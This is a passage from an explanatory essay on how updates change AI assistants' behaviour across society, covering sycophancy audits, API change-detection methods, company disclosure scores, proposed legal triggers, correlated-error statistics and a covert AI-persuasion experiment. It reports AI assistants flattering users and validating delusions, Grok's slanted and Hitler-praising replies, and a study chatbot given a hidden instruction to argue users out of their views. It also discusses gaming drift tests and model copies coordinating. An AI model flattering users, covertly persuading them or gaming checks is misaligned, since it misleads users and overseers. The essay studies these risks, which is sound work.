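*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in how ChatGPT's models respond to delusions and conspiracy theories. Another AI model played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Graders then looked for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

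The researchers tested GPT-5 through its programming interface in early October 2025. They compared the results with those of SpiralBench, a public benchmark that had used the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

Kirgis and colleagues used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI describes as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. They present this as a change in a model whose version had stayed the same, but OpenAI may simply have updated the model. Anyone relying on the August results would still have a problem, but OpenAI would not have altered a version it had promised to keep fixed.

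The size of the reversal is also uncertain. The estimate rests on 14 conversations per date, graded by an AI model, and the August ones came from an earlier run of the benchmark. The simulated user could also have behaved differently in October, and a small difference early in a conversation can grow over 20 turns. However, GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which makes a fault in the whole test less likely. GPT-5 probably changed a good deal, though perhaps by less than those figures suggest.

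The audit also gives a reason to test chat apps directly. Research assistants held the same conversations in the ChatGPT app, copying the messages in by hand. GPT-4o scored 7.40 for bad behaviour in the app and 12.70 through the programming interface, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app. OpenAI describes the two as closely matched. A researcher who tested only the programming interface would have overestimated how dangerous GPT-4o was for most users.

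### Cheaper ways to detect a change

Asking thousands of questions a day is expensive, and copying messages by hand is slow. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) instead send a model only the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the probabilities that the interface reports for the most likely tokens. They then compare the average probabilities from two dates using a permutation test like Vasilyev's.

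In trials on small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to programmers, for more than four months. At Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, they detected nine changes across 14 endpoints, or 2.2 a year per endpoint.

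Most interfaces, however, do not report probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many providers, reported them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that uses only the model's replies. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

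The method works because a low temperature exaggerates small differences. A model gives each possible token a score *z*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose token A's score is 0.01 higher than token B's, and a tiny update reverses that. With only these two tokens to choose from, the model's chance of choosing A changes as follows:

| Temperature | Before the update | After the update |
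|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% |

Detecting this reliably would take well over 100,000 replies from each date at a temperature of 1, but usually only about 15 at 0.01. The scores are invented, but the researchers found suitable prompts for most of the commercial endpoints they tried, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the test on 131 endpoints and put its cost at a thirtieth of that of comparable methods.

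Both methods can detect changes too small for any reader to notice, but neither can distinguish new weights from a new type of chip. They are best used as alarms that prompt researchers to run a longer set of questions. They also monitor programming interfaces, which the GPT-4o results show can represent the app poorly.

### What companies let outsiders verify

Once researchers have detected a change, they usually need the company's records to find out what it was. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on 29 questions about these records, such as whether a customer can request a version that will not change and whether the company repeats its safety tests after an update. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

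Eight of the nine companies publish a list of changes, but these lists cover new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. Only two mark changes that affect safety. A company can also change the model behind a name without changing the name. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months.

No company lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one in its published safety evaluation. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-main" but does not explain how that model corresponds to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which programmers can request. Anthropic comes closest, because its report on Opus 4.7 identifies the released version as the one Anthropic tested. But some of the results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores among several internal versions, and customers still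 have to rely on Anthropic to tell them which version they are getting.

Better identification is possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, gives each version a code calculated from that version's contents, so a researcher can check later that the version is identical to the one they tested. A similar code for ChatGPT or Grok would have to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. A code for the weights alone would have been the same before and after Grok began praising Hitler.

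One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked them against the evidence and for consistency across similar cases, but did not score the companies independently. A second rater might well have scored some companies a point or two differently. The finding that no company offers a verifiable link is more reliable, since a single counterexample would disprove it and the researchers searched for one. The total scores are harder to interpret because they combine very different things, such as safety testing and how long a company supports old models. They measure what a company discloses, not how often it changes its assistant without announcing it.

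### Legal duties and a proposed trigger

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, and it includes duties to monitor systems after release. A code of practice adds measures on documentation and on reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall argue that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. European Commission guidelines give an indicative threshold based on the computing power used to modify a model, but it applies mainly to further training. The instructions that triggered Grok's misbehaviour in July 2025 required no training, so such a threshold would not have covered them.

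The US federal purchasing clauses of 2026 also depend on whether a change is material, and they require companies to notify only the agencies that buy from them. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing such wording with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
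| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing budget | Record it publicly within a fixed time |

The component trigger seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. Companies presumably keep internal records of such changes already, and a public entry could give only the date and the part affected. It could leave out the wording of a safety filter, since publishing that could help people get around the filter. With such an entry, Vasilyev might have learned within days why Opus 5 had become more neutral. Companies could also publish the entry after the change, so they would not have to delay urgent repairs such as OpenAI's Sunday-night patch against flattery.

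But a company can't record a change it doesn't know it has made. xAI restored Grok's old instructions by accident, and a bug made Claude Code lose its reasoning. For such accidents, the drift trigger is more useful, provided the prompts cover the behaviour that changed. None of the many tests OpenAI ran in April 2025, for example, measured sycophancy.

Drift tests also produce false alarms. If a company tests 20 models every week and each test has a 1% chance of one, it would have to investigate about ten false alarms a year. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss more real changes. AI developers could also learn to keep an assistant's answers to the test prompts steady while its other behaviour changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some of them secret, which would help but not solve the problem.

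A full safety evaluation is the most expensive of the three duties. If small improvements could trigger one, companies might delay useful repairs or combine them into one large update, which would be harder for outsiders to analyse. This duty should therefore apply only to large shifts. The proposal does not define how large, since its numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

Outsiders also need permission to check what companies disclose. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitors in ways that could discourage it. Cohere, which scored almost as many points as OpenAI, forbids benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight, possibly on condition that they publish their methods and notify the company. Testers should notify the company only after the test, because a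 company that knows which requests come from an auditor could handle those requests differently.

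## What the episodes show about uniform behaviour across a society

Some faults in these episodes lasted hours, and others lasted months. The table counts time from when each change went live.

| Episode | What changed | Who or what caused it | Reach | Time until noticed | Time until undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures, February 2024 | Tuning for images of people | A Google team that made no exception for history | Users of the image feature, number unknown | Almost three weeks until the outcry | Paused after three weeks |
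| ChatGPT's gibberish, February 2024 | Serving software | A faulty optimisation | Some users | Hours | Just over 7.5 hours after the first notice |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Weights | Reward signals that favoured pleasing answers | Roughly 230–460 million people | About two days | Rollback began after four days |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | System prompt | Someone xAI did not name | Readers of Grok's public replies | Hours | Hours |
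| Grok's praise for Hitler, July 2025 | Code feeding the prompt | Accidental return of old instructions | Readers of Grok's public replies | By the next morning | Account disabled after 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's replacement, August 2025 | Default model | A decision by OpenAI | Most ChatGPT users | Hours | Up to five days for paying users, never for free users |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Weights | A reward for one playful personality | A small share of ChatGPT's answers | Early, but the cause took about four months to find | Partly, from March 2026 |
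| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | A setting, stored reasoning and the system prompt | Three changes by Anthropic | Different groups of users | Days to weeks | 34, 15 and 4 days |

People usually noticed a fault within a day or two if it made a single answer look absurd. They took longer to notice the problem with Gemini's historical pictures, perhaps because few people ask for pictures of popes or German soldiers. Faults that appeared only as a pattern across many answers took the longest to explain.

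### Why shared errors do not cancel

The case for worrying about uniform assistants goes beyond the harm a single bad answer can do. It has three premises:

1. Many people consult the same assistant.
2. One update changes its default behaviour for nearly all of them.
3. Their errors then lean the same way, so they do not cancel when a society pools its judgments, as it does in an election or a market.

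The third premise rests on a standard result in statistics. Suppose *N* people each estimate what a new law will cost. Each estimate has an error with variance *s*², so it is typically off by about *s*. The correlation *r* between any two people's errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

To get the variance of the average estimate, add the variances of all the errors to the covariances of all the pairs and divide by *N*². There are *N* variances of *s*² and, counting each pair twice, *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*². The result is:

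(*Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*²) / *N*² = *s*²((1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*)

As more people take part, the first term in the last bracket shrinks but the second stays the same. The table applies the formula to a million people.

| Correlation *r* | Typical error of the average | Independent people who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001*s* | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.032*s* | About 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.10*s* | About 100 |
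| 0.2 | 0.45*s* | 5 |

With a correlation of 0.2, a million people are collectively no more accurate than five who think independently, and adding another million would barely improve their accuracy. These values of *r* are only examples, since none of the studies of these episodes measured it.

Correlated errors matter even in the many decisions where each person acts on their own answer and nothing is averaged. Suppose a million people ask whether they can safely stop taking a medicine, and each has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer. The expected number of dangerous answers is 10,000 whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the actual number will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. If the copies of the model always err together, so that either all give the dangerous answer or none do, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets it and a 1% chance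 that all million people do. Doctors and regulators can prepare for a steady number of cases much more easily than for a rare surge.

### How well the premises hold

Chance, context and memory make copies of the same model answer differently, so *r* is smaller than one might expect from their shared weights. It is still above zero, because an update can change the odds of a given answer for every user.

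Context matters most for flattery. If a landlord and a tenant each describe their dispute to a flattering assistant, it may tell both that they are right. Their errors about the dispute then point in opposite directions and roughly cancel. But experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that both people may also become too sure of themselves, which would not cancel. The April 2025 update is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can push a society towards one opinion, but better evidence that it can make many people overconfident at once. Grok's instructions of July 2025 fit the third premise more closely, because they moved its answers on many political questions in a particular direction for all users.

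An assistant can also make people's judgments more alike by giving them better information. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary model brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Suppose an assistant cuts each person's typical error from *s* to 0.5*s* but raises the correlation between people's errors from 0 to 0.2. Each person is more accurate, but the typical error of the average of a million people's judgments rises from 0.001*s* to 0.22*s*. The real loss would be smaller, because people who read the same newspapers and talk to the same neighbours already make correlated errors.

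Switching to a rival should help if different companies' assistants make different mistakes. If people split evenly among four assistants with unrelated errors, only a quarter of all pairs of people would use the same one. A correlation of 0.2 among users of the same assistant would then become 0.05 across the population, and the typical error of the average would fall from 0.45*s* to 0.22*s*.

Rival assistants may not be fully independent of one another. In Vasilyev's test of five chatbot configurations, they rarely disagreed about whether a presidential action had been good or bad. Their scores, on a scale from −5 to +5, differed by more than one point in only 12% of comparisons. They did disagree on some subjects. Scores for changes to the federal judiciary ranged from −5 to +5, and expanded admissions of asylum seekers got a positive score in 54% of responses and a negative one in 29%.

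Chatbots may agree because they are right, so agreement alone does not show that they share an error. But Vasilyev warns that models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Three of the five configurations ran on Claude models, which probably made agreement look more common than it is across the industry.

An update can also make competing assistants more alike. When Mistral changed its assistant in September 2026, the assistant's scores for presidential actions moved 40% closer to the average of the other four configurations, but its judgments of hypothetical reforms did not move closer. Mistral users who wanted a second opinion on presidents then got one that differed less from the others.

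Competing assistants protect users better against a sudden fault in one of them than against errors they learned from the same books and websites. Grok began praising Hitler when xAI's old instructions returned, but Claude and Gemini did not, and OpenAI's reward signals changed only its own model. In either case, someone who checked a startling answer against another company's assistant would probably have discovered the problem.

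Settings can also reduce the shared error, but only if people use them. If one user in ten chose settings that removed it completely, both members of a random pair would still be on the default 81% of the time, so a correlation of 0.2 would fall only to about 0.16. The typical error of the average would fall from 0.45*s* to 0.40*s*. Most Claude Code users kept the default effort level even after Anthropic pointed out the choice, so one in ten may be too high an estimate for ordinary chat.

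AI assistants create a new risk less because they give many people the same advice than because a company can change that advice quickly and quietly. Doctors follow national guidelines and thousands of schools use the same textbook, so one mistake could affect a whole generation before AI assistants existed. But a guideline usually has a date and a published text that critics can compare with the previous edition, and a doctor who knows the patient can depart from it. An assistant may give its advice directly to someone who does not know that the advice was different last week.

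### Common cause and coordination

In the episodes whose cause is known, the copies of a model changed together because the maker changed something they all used, much as an error at the printing press puts the same misprint in every copy of a newspaper. This is a simpler explanation than the copies acting together, though they may appear to be doing so when millions of conversations change on the same day.

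Anthropic's Jason Clinton described this arrangement in a comment quoted by Willison (2024), writing that every part of the service was "loading the same model file running exactly the same software". He meant to reassure users that Claude had not changed since its launch, but the shared file and software also explain how all copies can change at once without communicating. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) adds that, at least for the foreseeable future, instances of a model have separate contexts and do not share memory.

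Evidence of coordination could include copies exchanging messages about a common aim, one copy's behaviour depending on what it expected the others to do, or copies working around the maker's attempt to correct them. Nothing like this appears in the episodes. Grok stopped bringing up South Africa after xAI restored its earlier prompt. The goblins did persist after OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged them, but they were also in the training data, which is another cause shared by all the copies.

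In a few cases, errors passed from one conversation to another, through the threads and web pages that Grok read and through OpenAI's reuse of old answers in training. These links deserve attention because they can make a fault spread or grow without anyone planning it.

Copies are also less separate when they work as agents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers cases in which one instance of Claude exchanges messages with others, directing them and reading their results. The constitution tells Claude not to collude with other copies of itself in unsafe behaviour, so Anthropic evidently treats coordination as a possible danger. The chatbot episodes neither confirm that danger nor rule it out.

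### Who could change the answers

If the maker is the common cause of an assistant's behaviour, it matters who inside the company can change that behaviour. In 2024 the team that tuned Gemini had a reasonable aim but made no exception for historical requests. Testing a few of these would have exposed the problem, and someone with the authority to delay the launch could then have fixed it.

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter people, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. Users' ratings helped shape the new personality, although no user had chosen it for everyone. People at OpenAI decided how much those ratings should count and approved the release. A rule about who may edit the model would not have prevented this, because everyone involved was doing their job.

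xAI's accounts of February and May 2025 describe a simpler failure, in which one person changed Grok's instructions without proper approval. Companies know how to guard against this. Banks require two people to authorise large payments, and software firms can block any change that a second engineer has not reviewed. Such controls work if the company enforces them and they cover every route by which text can reach the model, including code updates like the one that restored Grok's old instructions in July.

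Elon Musk's influence over Grok is harder to guard against, because an owner can overrule or replace a reviewer. When Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation changed to suit him, the change was not a malfunction from the company's point of view. The remaining checks are mostly outside the company: journalists who compare answers, users who leave, customers who write conditions into contracts, and courts and regulators.

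Deliberate changes are probably a greater danger to public opinion than accidents, even though most of the changes in the table were accidents. There is no particular reason why an accident would favour one side for long, and the company usually wants to fix it. Someone who wants to influence people can choose a subtle slant, keep it in place and avoid the absurd answers that exposed Grok. The table cannot show how often this happens, because it contains only changes that came to light.

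### Visible faults and unnoticed ones

Uniformity also has advantages, such as making rare faults visible. Suppose an assistant gives a bizarre reply once in 100,000 answers. Someone who gets ten answers a day would expect to wait about 27 years to see one, but 100 million such users would together see about 10,000 a day, and somebody would post a screenshot. When a human adviser gives dreadful advice once in a career, the client may never learn that it was unusual.

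Corrections can spread just as fast. GPT-5 gave less sycophantic answers to far more people than any training course for human advisers could reach. If every user had had a separately trained assistant, someone would have had to find and fix the fault in each one.

This advantage depends on someone noticing. GPT-4o's milder flattery lasted for months after the rollback, and outsiders know about the five days on which Opus 5 became more neutral only because of Vasilyev's test. If people had relied on many different advisers, some advisers would not have changed, and their clients might have noticed the contrast. When everyone's assistant changes together, people lose the most obvious comparison unless they use a rival or have kept old answers.

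A company should therefore not take silence as evidence that an update was harmless.

### What an unnoticed slant might do

The best evidence on how far an unnoticed slant could move opinion comes from an experiment that deliberately created one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and other familiar features. Participants first used it for four weeks to get used to it and begin to trust it.

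The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

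Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the proposal, the covert effect would have been about 1 percentage point and the open one 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert ballot effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have been zero.

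Covert persuasion was weak partly because it seldom happened. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service to give the chatbot more chances to raise the subject, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income saw more arguments but did not change their minds more.

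Some participants became suspicious. On average, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than people with the ordinary version. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much during the study. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that wanted a larger effect would have to push harder, and would then be easier to catch. Asking the chatbot the same questions regularly, as in Vasilyev's test, could expose such a slant.

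The result makes it unlikely that a few hidden lines in a prompt could swing opinion by 10 or 20 points in two months, at least if the model raises the subject only in passing. But if a third of an electorate used one assistant as heavily as the participants, who were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, a 1-point shift among those users would move overall opinion by a third of a point. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the overall shift would be about 1.2 points. Either shift could decide a very close vote, although Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections.

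The earlier calculation shows why such a small push can matter. If a million independent opinions have a standard deviation of *s*, chance typically moves their average by only 0.001*s*. A slant that pushed everyone the same way by 0.034*s* would move the average 34 times as far, yet individuals would probably not notice a change in their own views. The experiment's arguments opposed each person's existing opinion, so they moved some people towards the policy and others away from it, whereas a company with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction.

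A separate test in the study may be a better guide to what happens when people raise a subject themselves. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present a more positive view to some of them and a balanced view to the rest. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who asked Grok a political question in July 2025 was in a similar position, since the slant was in the answer to their own question.

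Such questions make up a small share of conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026. Elections and voting made up 0.51% of them, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. A small share can still involve many people, since 0.51% of 100 million conversations is 510,000.

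Several features of the experiment could make its estimate too low. The instruction was restrained, nobody retrained the model to be persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study. They had used the service for only a month before the covert arguments began, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. Other features could make the estimate too high. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions and added features that made it come up more often. The experiment measured only political attitudes, not the harm an assistant does when it encourages someone to stop taking medication or gives thousands of programmers the same faulty code.

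### What the companies say about scale

OpenAI drew two lessons about scale from the flattery episode. In its first statement, it wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference", and its remedy included a choice of personalities. Three days later, it concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", because even a subtle update could change how people used ChatGPT.

Giving users more choice works well for differences in taste, but it does less about shared errors. A candid personality and a quirky one can run on the same weights and get the same fact wrong. The goblins, for example, also appeared outside the Nerdy personality.

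In Claude's constitution, Anthropic explains that because many people with different needs send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, most are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude should tell them. But some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

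The usual ratings can miss the harm that flattery does to a small share of users. If a million people tell an assistant about a big decision, and one in 1,000 of them is having a breakdown, replying to everyone with the same enthusiasm reaches 1,000 people in danger. The average satisfaction score could still be high, because enthusiasm may suit most of the others.

The constitution also warns that Claude's errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" in ways that may be harder to correct. This is one reason it tells Claude to prefer conventional behaviour and to raise concerns before taking drastic action alone. It says that nudging people towards Claude's views could have an "outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. It asks Claude to help people reason for themselves and to avoid "a homogenization of views". By default, Claude should not offer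 its own opinion on subjects such as abortion.

A model may not meet these aims. Reticence also cannot remove every shared influence, because an assistant that gives no opinion still mentions some facts and arguments and leaves out others. But Anthropic at least identifies the right problem, since a reply that would be harmless from one adviser can be a mistake when millions of people get it.

Anthropic's concern about scale extends to the abuse of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic asks.

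If 1,000 officials each have an independent 1% chance of refusing an illegal order, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If 1,000 copies of a model each have the same 1% chance but their decisions are perfectly correlated, the chance that any of them refuses is still only 1%. Reliable training could make that chance much higher and lead all 1,000 copies to refuse at once, which no group of officials could guarantee. But whoever controls that training could also remove the refusal from every copy with a single update.
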